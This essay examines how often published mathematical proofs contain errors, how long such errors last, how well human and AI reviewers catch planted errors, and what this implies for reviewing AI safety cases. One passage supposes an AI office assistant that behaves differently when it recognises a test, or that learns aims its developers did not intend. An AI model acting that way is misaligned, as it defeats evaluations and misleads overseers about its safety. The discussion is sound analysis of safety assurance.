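How many theorems count as false depends on how literally one reads them. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal into Lean. An AI audit found that in 7 of the papers the theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial. For instance, a theorem about random polynomials of degree *n* fails for *n* = 2, and another theorem needs a certain set to be non-empty.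 By early October 2026, other people had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, with the missing assumptions restored. These proofs are strong evidence that the theorems are true, but not necessarily that the original proofs are correct. The other ten statements have no formal proof yet, which does not suggest that they are false. However, the sample favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean, and *Annals* papers get more attention than most.

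For papers that no referee has approved, Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a search for false theorems. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger and his colleagues had an AI model extract the main theorems from 656 preprints and look for explicit counterexamples, which then went through a verification step. The search turned up some problem in 64% of the papers:

- In 28%, the authors' meaning was clear but the theorem failed if read literally.
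- In 30%, the error had a simple repair.
- In 6%, a central claim needed reworking.

This method finds only false statements, so it would miss a broken proof of a true theorem. It can also miss a false theorem whose counterexample is hard to construct. The 6% is therefore not an estimate of all serious flaws.

Among 137 preprints from the following two months, the share with a major problem fell to 1.5% (two papers). Gehrunger thinks authors had probably begun to run AI checks themselves and fix what they found, but adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If that explains the drop, the model found fewer errors but the papers did not improve.

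### Why a theorem often survives its proof

Mathematicians usually believe a theorem before they can prove it. They work out small cases, notice a pattern and look for counterexamples, which eliminates many false conjectures. By the time someone writes a proof, the claim has already passed tests that do not depend on the proof, so an error in the proof does not weaken that earlier evidence.

People can also catch a false theorem because it contradicts an established result or implies something far too good to be true. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a proof in which he confused a ratio of averages with an average of ratios. If the proof had worked, it would also have yielded what he calls a spectacular result about the limits of quantum computers. That could have been a warning, but the mistake remained until Lijie Chen, a visiting student,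 found it years later. Chen then proved the paper's stated results another way.

Using a theorem also tests it. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since the 1970s that a theorem becomes credible only after other mathematicians have read, criticised and generalised it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) repeats the argument against OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts. Someone who applies a theorem to a new problem and gets a sensible answer has tested its conclusion, perhaps without reading the proof. Most of this testing happens after publication, so a referee's approval doesn't reflect it.

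Aaronson's own record fits the pattern. The post lists five errors. Three were flawed proofs, and he or others recovered the main results in all three cases. The other two were claims without proofs, and both turned out to be wrong. One was a conjecture that a quantum money scheme was secure, and the other came from misreading simulation data. An earlier post had listed four more errors, which left the papers' main messages intact. One reader objected that a false conjecture is not really a mistake, which is fair, but someone who had relied on the scheme's security would have been just as exposed.

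But the impression that theorems usually turn out to be true even when their proofs are flawed could also come from which errors get found. Aaronson says that if a major error goes unnoticed for decades, nobody really cared about that part of the paper. Suppose 100 flawed proofs have true theorems and another 100 have false ones. The true theorems are useful, so people build on them, and in 30 cases someone finds the gap and repairs it. Most of the false theorems lead nowhere, so only 10 are found. Mathematicians would then know of 40 flawed proofs, three-quarters of them with true theorems, although only half of all the flawed proofs had true theorems.

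The bias can also run the other way. Castillo-Ramirez says he can check a counterexample in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Once someone looks, false theorems should therefore be easier to expose than faulty proofs of true ones, and a search like Gehrunger's finds only false theorems. Bergman's sample avoids much of the first problem because he read papers soon after publication, before anyone could know which would matter. That is a good reason to prefer his 39% to the general impression that false theorems are rare, even though the numbers are small.

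### Does the same comfort apply to alignment?

For an alignment argument, the counterpart of Bergman's 39% is the chance that the system is misaligned if the argument is flawed. That chance is one input to P(X|not A), the probability of disaster when the argument fails.

For modest claims that daily use can test, the share of flawed safety arguments with false conclusions might be lower than in mathematics. Developers, like mathematicians, form a view of their conclusion before they write the argument. A company may have used its office assistant internally for months, compared it with earlier models and read thousands of its answers, and it still has that experience if a reviewer later finds a bad inference in the safety case. If the claim is that the assistant rarely lies about ordinary office work, daily use also keeps testing it, because people would soon catch an assistant that lied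 often.

One objection is that those observations are usually already premises of the argument. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, observations meant to support the conclusion may mislead for the same reason the argument does. Mathematicians do not have this problem, since a polynomial has the same roots whether or not anyone is testing a conjecture on it. Testing is also a poor guide to behaviour that is rare, or that would appear only once a system had more power than it has now.

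Mathematicians can also choose which theorems to claim. One who finds a counterexample can drop or weaken the claim and lose little more than time, so published theorems are claims that have already survived their authors' doubts. A company that has spent heavily on a model needs to conclude that this particular model is safe to release, and has strong reasons to keep arguing for that conclusion after its first argument fails.

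Repairing an alignment argument also sacrifices more than repairing a theorem. Requiring *n* to be at least 3 fixes a theorem without losing anything useful, because nobody needed the case *n* = 2. The argument about the office assistant can be fixed in the same way, by assuming that users never ask about anything the testers could not verify. Real users will ask about such things, so the repaired argument would be valid but would no longer apply to the product.

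The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to believe about an AI system before hearing any argument. Someone who thinks models trained in the usual way nearly always turn out honest enough for office work might say 5% of flawed arguments for such a model have a false conclusion. Someone who thinks capable models often learn aims their developers did not intend might say 80%. With the 11% residual flaw probability from the earlier example, the first person would put the chance that an approved argument has a false conclusion at about 0.6%, and the second at about 9%. Mathematics can't settle which of them is right. The optimistic figure is easier to defend for a narrow claim that everyday use keeps testing than for a claim about how a more capable system would behave in situations nobody has observed.

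## How long errors in accepted proofs have lasted

A proof that has stood for twenty years without complaint seems safer than one that a referee approved last month. How much safer depends on how quickly mathematicians find the errors that referees miss. Nine of the eleven cases in the table below come from *Proof errors*, the cryptographer Bernstein's dated list of notices that report mistakes in published proofs. *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* (Brent, 2021) gives the dates for Alfred Kempe's proof, and *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (Hadzihasanovic, 2020) gives those for the proof by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky. The table leaves out the proofs about the security of ciphers that Bernstein also lists.

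| Authors and subject | Published | Error made public | Years | How it came out | State of the claim after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, map colouring | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | A reader found the bad step | Unproved until 1976 |
| Roos, homological algebra | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Counterexample | False as stated, true with an extra condition |
| Baker, complex functions | 1970 | 2018 | 48 | A reader found a flaw, and two others disproved the claim | False |
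| Roby, algebra | 1976 | 2024 | 48 | Work on a machine-checked proof | A lemma that "seems to be false" |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, higher categories | 1991 | 1998 | 7 | Proof of a contradictory result | False |
| Nakamura and Uhlmann, elasticity | 1994 | 2003 | 9 | Authors' notice | Unproved |
| Alesker, convex sets | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Author's notice | Unknown |
| Biss, topology | 2002 | 2017 | 15 | Author's retraction | Withdrawn |
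| Biss and Farb, group theory | 2005 | 2009 | 4 | Authors' retraction | Open |
| Brams, Jones and Klamler, fair division | 2006 | 2008 | 2 | Counterexamples | False in part |
| Brandão and Plenio, quantum information | 2010 | 2022 | 12 | Notice by the authors and five colleagues | Unproved |

The median is 11 years. The mean is almost 19, because three of the errors lasted more than 40 years.

Some of these dates are debatable, but the median does not move much. Voevodsky dated his paper with Kapranov to 1989 rather than 1991, and an early version of the refutation was circulating privately in 1997. Any of these dates gives a gap of six to nine years, so the median stays at 11. For Nakamura and Uhlmann, Alesker, Biss, and Biss and Farb, the table gives the year the authors withdrew the claim, but someone may have found the error long before. This matters only for Biss's 2002 paper, since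 the other three are already below the median. If the error in that paper was public within nine years, the median falls to 9.

The five claims in the table that were false, or seemed to be, lasted 2, 7, 41, 48 and 48 years, even though a counterexample is quick to check. Somebody first has to doubt a theorem enough to look for a counterexample, and meanwhile other people build on it. Several later generalisations used Baker's argument, and Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith, who disproved his claim, had to add a summary of the other papers the error affected.

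### Kempe's two swaps

Kempe wanted to prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and looked for a way to free one colour for the missing country.

If the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order, his method works. He starts at the red neighbour and follows every trail of red and green countries. If no trail reaches the green neighbour, he swaps red and green along all of them. The red neighbour turns green, no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and red is free for the missing country. If a trail reaches the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. He can then swap blue and yellow along every trail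 from the blue neighbour without changing the yellow one, which frees blue.

With five neighbours, one colour has to appear twice, as in the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. In the hardest case, Kempe made two swaps, one to turn the first blue neighbour yellow and one to turn the other green. A red-green wall contains the first swap, and a red-yellow wall contains the second, but the two walls can cross at a red country. The first swap may then turn some of the yellow countries in the red-yellow wall blue, opening a gap through which the second swap can reach the green neighbour and turn it blue. The missing country is then next to a blue country again.

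Each of the two colour swaps in Kempe's proof is safe on its own. A reader who checked them one at a time would have approved both, and for 11 years nobody publicly objected. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that doing both can fail, though he saved enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. According to Brent, Peter Guthrie Tait's separate proof of 1880 also stood for 11 years, and the first correct proof, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken in 1976, used some of Kempe's ideas along with a computer check of 1,834 configurations. The theorem was true, but mathematicians took 86 years to prove it after Heawood found the error.

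A safety case could easily contain Kempe's kind of mistake. A company might test two safeguards on its office assistant separately and find that each works, even though switching one on changes the conditions the other needs.

### Roos and the missing condition

In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a result about endless chains of objects

S₀ ← S₁ ← S₂ ← …

in which a map f leads from each object back to the one before it. Mathematicians attach to such a chain a quantity called lim¹ (the "derived limit"), which measures an obstruction. For ordinary commutative groups, lim¹ is zero exactly when, for every list of elements y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, the equations

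xᵢ − f(xᵢ₊₁) = yᵢ

have a solution for all i at once.

This is easy if every map is onto, meaning that it reaches every element of its target. We can start with x₀ = 0, choose x₁ so that f(x₁) = −y₀, then x₂ so that f(x₂) = x₁ − y₁, and so on forever. Each choice is possible because the maps are onto.

Roos's theorem extended this conclusion to abelian categories, a much more abstract setting in which objects need not have any elements to choose. It required only that infinite products behave well. Neeman's *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* constructs what he called strange abelian categories, which meet Roos's condition but violate his conclusion. The theorem is natural to believe because it holds in all the familiar cases, and Neeman wrote that "many people since have known and used" it. He kept his account short and non-technical so that those people could follow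 it. Pierre Deligne, one of the best-known mathematicians of the period, added an appendix that explains the counterexample another way.

The repair was small. Carelli and Ivanov (2023) explain in *Transfinite version of the Mittag-Leffler condition* that Roos proved the theorem holds if the category also has a generator, a single object whose maps into other objects are enough to tell any two different maps apart. Neeman's example shows that the theorem can fail without this condition. Mathematicians still use the corrected theorem; *Homotopy limits of complexes* (2026) relies on it and credits Roos and Ofer Gabber.

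The category of commutative groups has a generator, and so do categories of modules, the generalised vector spaces in which many algebraists work, so Roos's theorem gave correct answers there. Most uses of the theorem over the 41 years were probably of this kind. If so, each correct answer made the theorem look more reliable without testing it in a case where it could fail.

### A counterexample that the author did not accept

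Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that algebraic systems called ∞-groupoids could record everything about a space that survives stretching and bending. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to have proved a version of this using strict ∞-groupoids, in which the rules for combining things hold exactly. In weak ∞-groupoids, the two sides of a rule only have to be connected by a further adjustment, which the system records.

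Seven years later, Simpson proved in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that strict systems cannot describe even the ordinary sphere, the surface of a ball. In a strict system, certain two-dimensional pieces combine to exactly the same result in either order. On the sphere, changing the order takes a movement, and a strict system loses the information carried by that movement. Simpson showed that if two of the 1991 paper's propositions were true, one of its main corollaries had to be false, but he did not say which line was wrong.

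Simpson wrote that the basic phenomenon was well known, and that Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had proved a similar limit before Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky had correctly noted that this earlier result covered only a narrower kind of groupoid. In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), the slides of a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Voevodsky recalled that he and Kapranov had considered a critique like Simpson's and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's preprint.

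Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the mistake, so outsiders could not tell whether the error was in the original paper or in the counterexample. Second, both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody openly challenged them on it. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be* (2015), Voevodsky went through the details for years without getting far. He finally concluded that he and Kapranov had proved the claim in all the difficult cases, but that it failed in a simple one they "never bothered to check".

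Even then, nobody had published the exact location of the error. Hadzihasanovic did so in 2020. The error is a sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which asserts that a series of elementary moves always leads from one diagram to another. He gave an example where no such series exists. Other mathematicians had already suspected that lemma in an online discussion. Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the first half of the 1991 paper.

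The error lasted 7, 22 or 29 years, depending on whether one counts to the refutation, the author's acceptance or the discovery of the faulty step. Using 22 years in the table instead of 7 raises the median to 12. For someone deciding whether to rely on the theorem, the right end date is 1998, because after that a reader could find a serious published argument against it. But some people with a stake in the answer would not have acted on that argument. If a critic shows that a safety case's conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step, the company has the same excuse Voevodsky had for not accepting the refutation, and it has more money at stake.

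### Why trusted authors go unchecked

Another of Voevodsky's papers, written in 1992 and 1993, had a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. The paper was on motivic cohomology, a theory that applies tools from the study of shapes to algebraic equations. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work from 1993 on, but none of them noticed the mistake. It came to light only in 1999 or 2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the material and Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but Voevodsky found a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

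He did not think this was bad luck, because in his view a technical argument by a trusted author that is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". This is plausible, since checking such a paper might take weeks and the reader expects to find no errors, because the author is careful and similar arguments have worked before. The reader also thinks it likely that somebody else has already checked it, and so accepts the result and gets on with other work. If everyone reasons this way, a paper can gain hundreds of readers without anyone checking it, and its growing reputation makes the next reader even less likely to do so.

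Nautilus reports two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky, or 3%. That is roughly a tenth of the rate George Bergman found in the papers he reviewed. Voevodsky may have been ten times as careful as those authors, but people may also have found a smaller share of his mistakes, for the reason he gave. The 3% includes only errors that somebody noticed, and one of the two came to light only because Deligne checked the argument step by step.

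An alignment argument from a leading laboratory could easily fit Voevodsky's description. It would be long and technical, its authors would be among the most respected in the field, and once reviewers had accepted a few such arguments, later ones would look much like them.

### What the table leaves out

The table contains only errors that someone has found, which lowers the median lifetime. Suppose 100 flawed proofs were all published in 2006, and readers find half of the remaining flaws every 20 years. The true median lifetime is 20 years. By 2026 readers would have found 50 of the flaws, half of them within the first 8.3 years, so a list of known errors compiled that year would give a median of about 8 years. By 2046 the list would contain 75 errors and its median would be 13.6 years, even though readers had kept finding flaws at the same rate.

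The same effect probably affects the table. The four claims published by 1976 have a median of 44.5 years, and the seven published since 1991 have a median of 8. An error in a 2010 paper cannot yet have lasted more than 16 years, so these medians don't show that mathematicians now find errors five times as fast. If some papers from the 1990s contain errors that last as long as Baker's, those errors won't appear in a table like this until the 2040s.

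Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Statisticians have good methods for handling these "censored" lifetimes because the researchers know how many patients survived, but nobody knows how many flaws in proofs remain undiscovered. If fewer than half of all serious flaws ever become public, which is plausible given how rarely mathematicians publish corrections, then the median flaw lasts forever and the 11-year figure applies only to an unusual minority.

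Fame biases the table the other way, toward long-lived errors. People retell the story of an error that survived for four decades, but one that lasts a few months often disappears into a revised version. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in an important 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it appeared, and the new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Cases like that are easy to leave off a list of long-lived errors. Bernstein complains that Wikipedia's list consists mainly of old examples, which can give the impression that the problem has gone away, so he deliberately included newer ones. That tends to lower the median, since newer cases can't have lasted long. The eleven cases are a mixture of famous failures and recent notices, and no statistical method can make them a random sample.

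Bernstein's latest entry, from October 2026, is a set of counterexamples by the company Axiom Math to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, a project that occupied mathematicians for much of the twentieth century. Systematic searches like this one reach papers that nobody was rereading, so they could raise the median lifetime of known errors for some years, even while mathematicians catch errors in new papers faster than before.

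### What years without an objection are worth

If readers find flaws at a steady rate, with a median lifetime of m years, the odds that a proof is flawed halve for every m years that pass without a found error. After t years, the odds have been multiplied by 2 to the power of −t/m. The table below starts from Bergman's figure of one flawed paper in three after refereeing. It compares the 11-year median with a 50-year median, which is only a guess at what the median might be if undiscovered errors were counted too.

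| Years without a found error | Chance of a flaw if the median is 11 years | Chance of a flaw if the median is 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 11 | 20% | 30% |
| 22 | 11% | 27% |
| 44 | 3% | 21% |

The choice of median therefore matters a great deal. With the optimistic median, a proof that has stood for 44 years is very probably sound, but with the other it is only moderately less likely to contain an error than when it was published. The rate at which errors are found is also unlikely to be steady. People read most papers soon after publication, if at all, so later years without a reported error should count for less than early ones.

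Readers find errors, so a year in which nobody opens a paper is no evidence that it is correct. In 2016 Mladen Vassilev-Missana published an identity about prime numbers in a refereed journal. Anyone could have disproved it by substituting 2, which gives about 1.216 on one side and 1.223 on the other. The identity stood for five years, but that added almost nothing to its credibility. The error was found after Léo Agélas used the identity in a claimed proof of a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis and sent the preprint to Brent, who traced the error to its source.

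Citations are a poor substitute for checks. Suppose a theorem has a 33% chance of being flawed and 500 authors cite it, but only five work through the proof, each with an independent 20% chance of noticing a flaw. If none of the five objects, the chance of a flaw falls to 14%. If none of the 500 had read the proof, it would still be 33%, apart from any evidence that came from applying the theorem. One careful reader can provide more assurance than decades of use. In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a paper on the motion of three bodies under gravity in a competition sponsored by the King of Sweden and Norway, and three eminent judges gave it the prize. While preparing the paper for the printer, the sub-editor Edvard Phragmén asked about passages he could not follow. By December 1889 Poincaré had admitted that his proof of the stability of the solar system was invalid, and the journal's editor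 had to recall the copies already sent out.

A proof can also go unchallenged because people have stopped using its result. After 1998, other mathematicians stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, and someone counting the years without a challenge might have taken that for acceptance. Before counting unchallenged years in favour of a proof, it helps to ask who has relied on it recently, and for what.

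Errors in an argument about an AI system have much less time to surface, since a company may replace its AI office assistant after six months. If the median time to find an error is 11 years, six months without finding one multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.97, which lowers the 11% residual flaw probability from the earlier example to 10.8%. The company could do much better by paying people to work through every step the way Deligne did, and by publishing the argument so that others can try. Six months of daily use would help less because it would test the claim only in the cases that happen to come up, as with Roos's theorem.

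## What referees check and how many errors they catch

A mathematician who referees a paper usually spends eight to ten hours on it. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, got this figure from 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors. He also collected 100 technical referee reports. Some papers take far longer. One interviewee thought 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered working on nothing else for about six weeks. Most journals ask for only one report on correctness, because a second referee would have to repeat all that work.

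Ten hours is rarely enough to check every line of a long proof, and most referees don't try. They look for the outline of the argument, decide which steps matter most, and read those closely. One expert opens a 70-page paper at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be". Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believed the second part because it seemed plausible. Referees also slow down where a result looks too strong for the methods used, or where the writing suddenly becomes vague. Andersen found the same pattern in interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises.

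Referees who read this way are good at finding errors where they expect them, but much worse at finding errors in steps that both they and the author consider routine, as readers presumably considered Kempe's two colour swaps. One editor remarked that mistakes must be hidden, since the author can't see them.

Published proofs also leave steps out on purpose, because a proof with every detail would be too long to follow. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, borrow the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between steps the author worked out but omitted to save space and steps the author never checked. Readers can't tell which kind of gap they are looking at from the published proof alone. Greiffenhagen found that referees seldom catch an outright mistake that destroys a result. Far more often they report that they can't follow a step.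 The author usually then supplies the detail, but occasionally the attempt exposes a real error.

The best-known example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent a summer on it and regularly emailed Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's lectures on the same proof without noticing the flaw. This is only one case, but the same expert missed the flaw in the same argument until he had to understand every step.

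### What an acceptance certifies

Editors told Greiffenhagen that they want a referee to be convinced that a paper is probably right. They hold the author responsible for its correctness, and one put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. They said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty" and that nobody should treat publication as a certificate of correctness. But according to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians wait until several experts have gone through a proof before they use the theorem without checking it themselves.

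Referee reports differ a great deal, and readers see neither the reports nor how editors used them. One referee certified that everything was correct, while another admitted to not having checked everything in detail but felt "quite comfortable with the overall structure". Some editors receive comments on only the first half of a paper and grudgingly publish it because they have already kept the author waiting for months.

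Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors to find out how common careful checking is, and 13 replied. Six editors wanted referees to check all proofs in detail, though one of them would have been satisfied with some, and five wanted referees to check some. The time editors expected referees to spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours. On average, the editors guessed that 52% of referees do a good job of checking, with 61% at top journals and 43% at middling ones.

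These are guesses by a handful of people, but they show why it matters who did the checking. Suppose a fifth of manuscripts have a serious flaw, and careful referees catch 80% of those while the rest catch 10%. If 52% of referees are careful, an accepted paper has about a 12% chance of a serious flaw. The chance is about 5% if a careful referee read it and 18% if a careless one did. If a company published its reviewers' reports on a safety case, with the hours spent and the sections read, outsiders could tell which kind of review it had received.

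Referees, like the readers Voevodsky described, go easier on trusted authors. They normally know who wrote the paper, and one editor told Geist and colleagues that with a well-known author, sometimes "almost nothing needs be checked". They also quote a mathematician who refereed a famous colleague's 50-page paper under time pressure. He could not tell whether his doubts came from the paper or from gaps in his own knowledge, and he tended to believe the proof because the author would take the blame for any error.

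Readers may learn almost nothing about a proof from a journal's approval, even when the proof turns out to be important. In 1953 *Econometrica* was considering Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's theorem on economic equilibrium, which economists would soon accept. As Geist and colleagues recount, the reviewer chosen to check the mathematics strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on another report a few lines long and comments from an associate editor who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly.

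### Mathematicians who disagree about one proof

Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees reach the same verdict, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, and four comparison sets from neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. So referees seem to agree more where papers rest on proofs. But they were judging whether papers were interesting as well as correct, and two referees can also agree because they both missed the same error.

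Mathematicians can disagree about a short proof even when they have time to read all of it. In 2013 Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Roughly a quarter said yes. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and the people who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds.

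That last result suggests that many of them knew of the objection but did not think it serious enough. More reading time would not have settled this, because the two sides had different standards for a proof. Greiffenhagen describes similar deadlocks in refereeing, where the author is sure of the proof and the referee remains unconvinced but can't point to an error.

Reviewers of an alignment argument have no common standard yet. Two experts could read the same 1,000 test answers from the office assistant, agree on every number, and still disagree about whether the answers justify calling it "honest". A panel could avoid some of these disagreements by deciding, before anyone reads the argument, how much evidence each claim needs.

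### Errors planted in medical papers

To measure a detection rate directly, someone has to know where the errors are. Medical journals have therefore planted errors in papers and sent the papers to their usual reviewers. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious drug trial containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The same year, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers.

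The largest experiment took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second analysis of the same experiment, reports the detection rates for the three reports.

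| Experiment | Reviews received | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | 29%, 30% and 33% of the major errors |

The averages are surprisingly close given that the papers and errors differed, but detection rates varied widely between errors. In the *BMJ* experiment, reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the study's context.

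Reviewers who approve a bad paper have usually found fewer of its errors than those who reject it. In Baxt's experiment, the 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found an average of 17% of the ten major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%. About two-thirds of all the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. So a flaw can survive review because nobody sees it, or because somebody sees it and thinks it is minor.

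Attempts to improve the reviewers had little success. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither changed the number of weaknesses found. Schroter and colleagues gave one group a day of training and another a package to study at home. On the next paper, the trained groups found on average 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, about one more than the 2.13 found by reviewers without training. Six months later the gap had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well the reviewers had done at the start.

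### What the medical figures can and can't tell us

The experiments may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one of the *BMJ* experiments said they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered to look for more. Someone counting errors would record three out of eight, even though the review gave the journal enough reason to reject the paper.

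A reviewer of a paper with nine major errors also has nine chances to become suspicious. If each error had an independent 29% chance of being noticed, only about 5% of reviewers would miss them all. But 24% of the reviewers without training failed to recommend rejection of the second paper. For an argument with a single serious flaw, the share of errors found is a better estimate of the detection rate than the share of reviewers who recommend rejection. If 20% of arguments had a serious flaw, and reviewers caught 29% of those and never rejected a sound argument, an approved argument would still have a 15% chance of a serious flaw.

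The reviewers were unpaid and had no stake in the outcome. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled several trials of reviewer training, reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of just under two hours on each paper, with or without training. Some reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles. A few then assumed that the papers must be good, while others looked harder.

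One study found more encouraging results when reviewers had an exact list of things to look for. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' ordinary reviews of about 120 clinical trials with reviews by junior researchers who had brief training and an online checklist. It measured how well each spotted missing information, such as how the trial had randomised its patients. The junior researchers caught 84% of the inadequate items, while the ordinary reviews mentioned 19%. The junior researchers also criticised 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20% for ordinary reviews.

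When a junior researcher with the checklist raised no objection to an item, the formula for odds multiplies the odds that the item was adequate by 0.63/0.16, or about 4. For ordinary reviews the factor is 0.80/0.81, or practically 1, so the lack of an objection gave almost no information about whether the item was adequate. This is a little unfair to the ordinary reviewers, who may have seen gaps and thought them not worth mentioning, but an outsider who has only the review can't tell when that happened.

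### AI reviewers

Researchers now run similar experiments on AI reviewers, which can read hundreds of altered papers at low cost. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning, with at most four per copy. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a small term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

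The best AI reviewer caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For mathematical errors alone, the best rates were 76% and 91%. On clean copies, most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%, though complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Differences between reviewers were huge, as the results for astrophysics show:

| AI reviewer | Mathematical errors caught | All errors caught |
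|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 45% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 33% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 55% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions and tools | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 74% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 76% | 61% |
| Skepthical, a team of specialised AI agents | 74% | 71% |

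Two small models that other researchers had trained specially on peer reviews caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. "An AI reviewer approved it" therefore means very little unless you know which system it was and what instructions it had.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got similar results with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Some of these systems date from March 2026, and Litvak notes that developers have since upgraded several models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The models caught nearly all of the first set of planted errors, so Litvak replaced it with a harder set. The 71% therefore depends on the choice of errors as well as the model's ability.

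*ProReviewer* (2026) reports much lower figures from a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, and the others caught 21% or less. These were open models, some of them very small, which must partly explain the gap. The scoring was also strict, since a catch counted only if the final review listed the error as a weakness. Sometimes the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review, much as Baxt's reviewers noticed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

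The 71% for AI and the 30% for medical reviewers are not directly comparable, because Zubeldia and colleagues and Litvak did not give their altered papers to human referees, and the errors were of different kinds. Other studies compare human and AI comments on the same papers. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), an AI reviewer of 20 computer architecture papers raised most of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, especially the major ones, and added between 4 and 54 comments per paper that matched no human concern. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found instead that humans and AI mostly criticised different paragraphs. Neither study shows whether the comments made only by humans or only by AI were correct.

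Planted errors are also easier to catch than many real ones, because the correct work around them can give them away. Zubeldia and colleagues wanted errors with a definite location, so that they could score them. An error of this kind contradicts the text around it, as a stray minus sign does when the rest of the derivation has a plus. Kempe's error lay in combining two correct swaps, and nothing nearby contradicted it. Nobody has measured how often AI reviewers catch flaws like Kempe's when they don't already know the answer.

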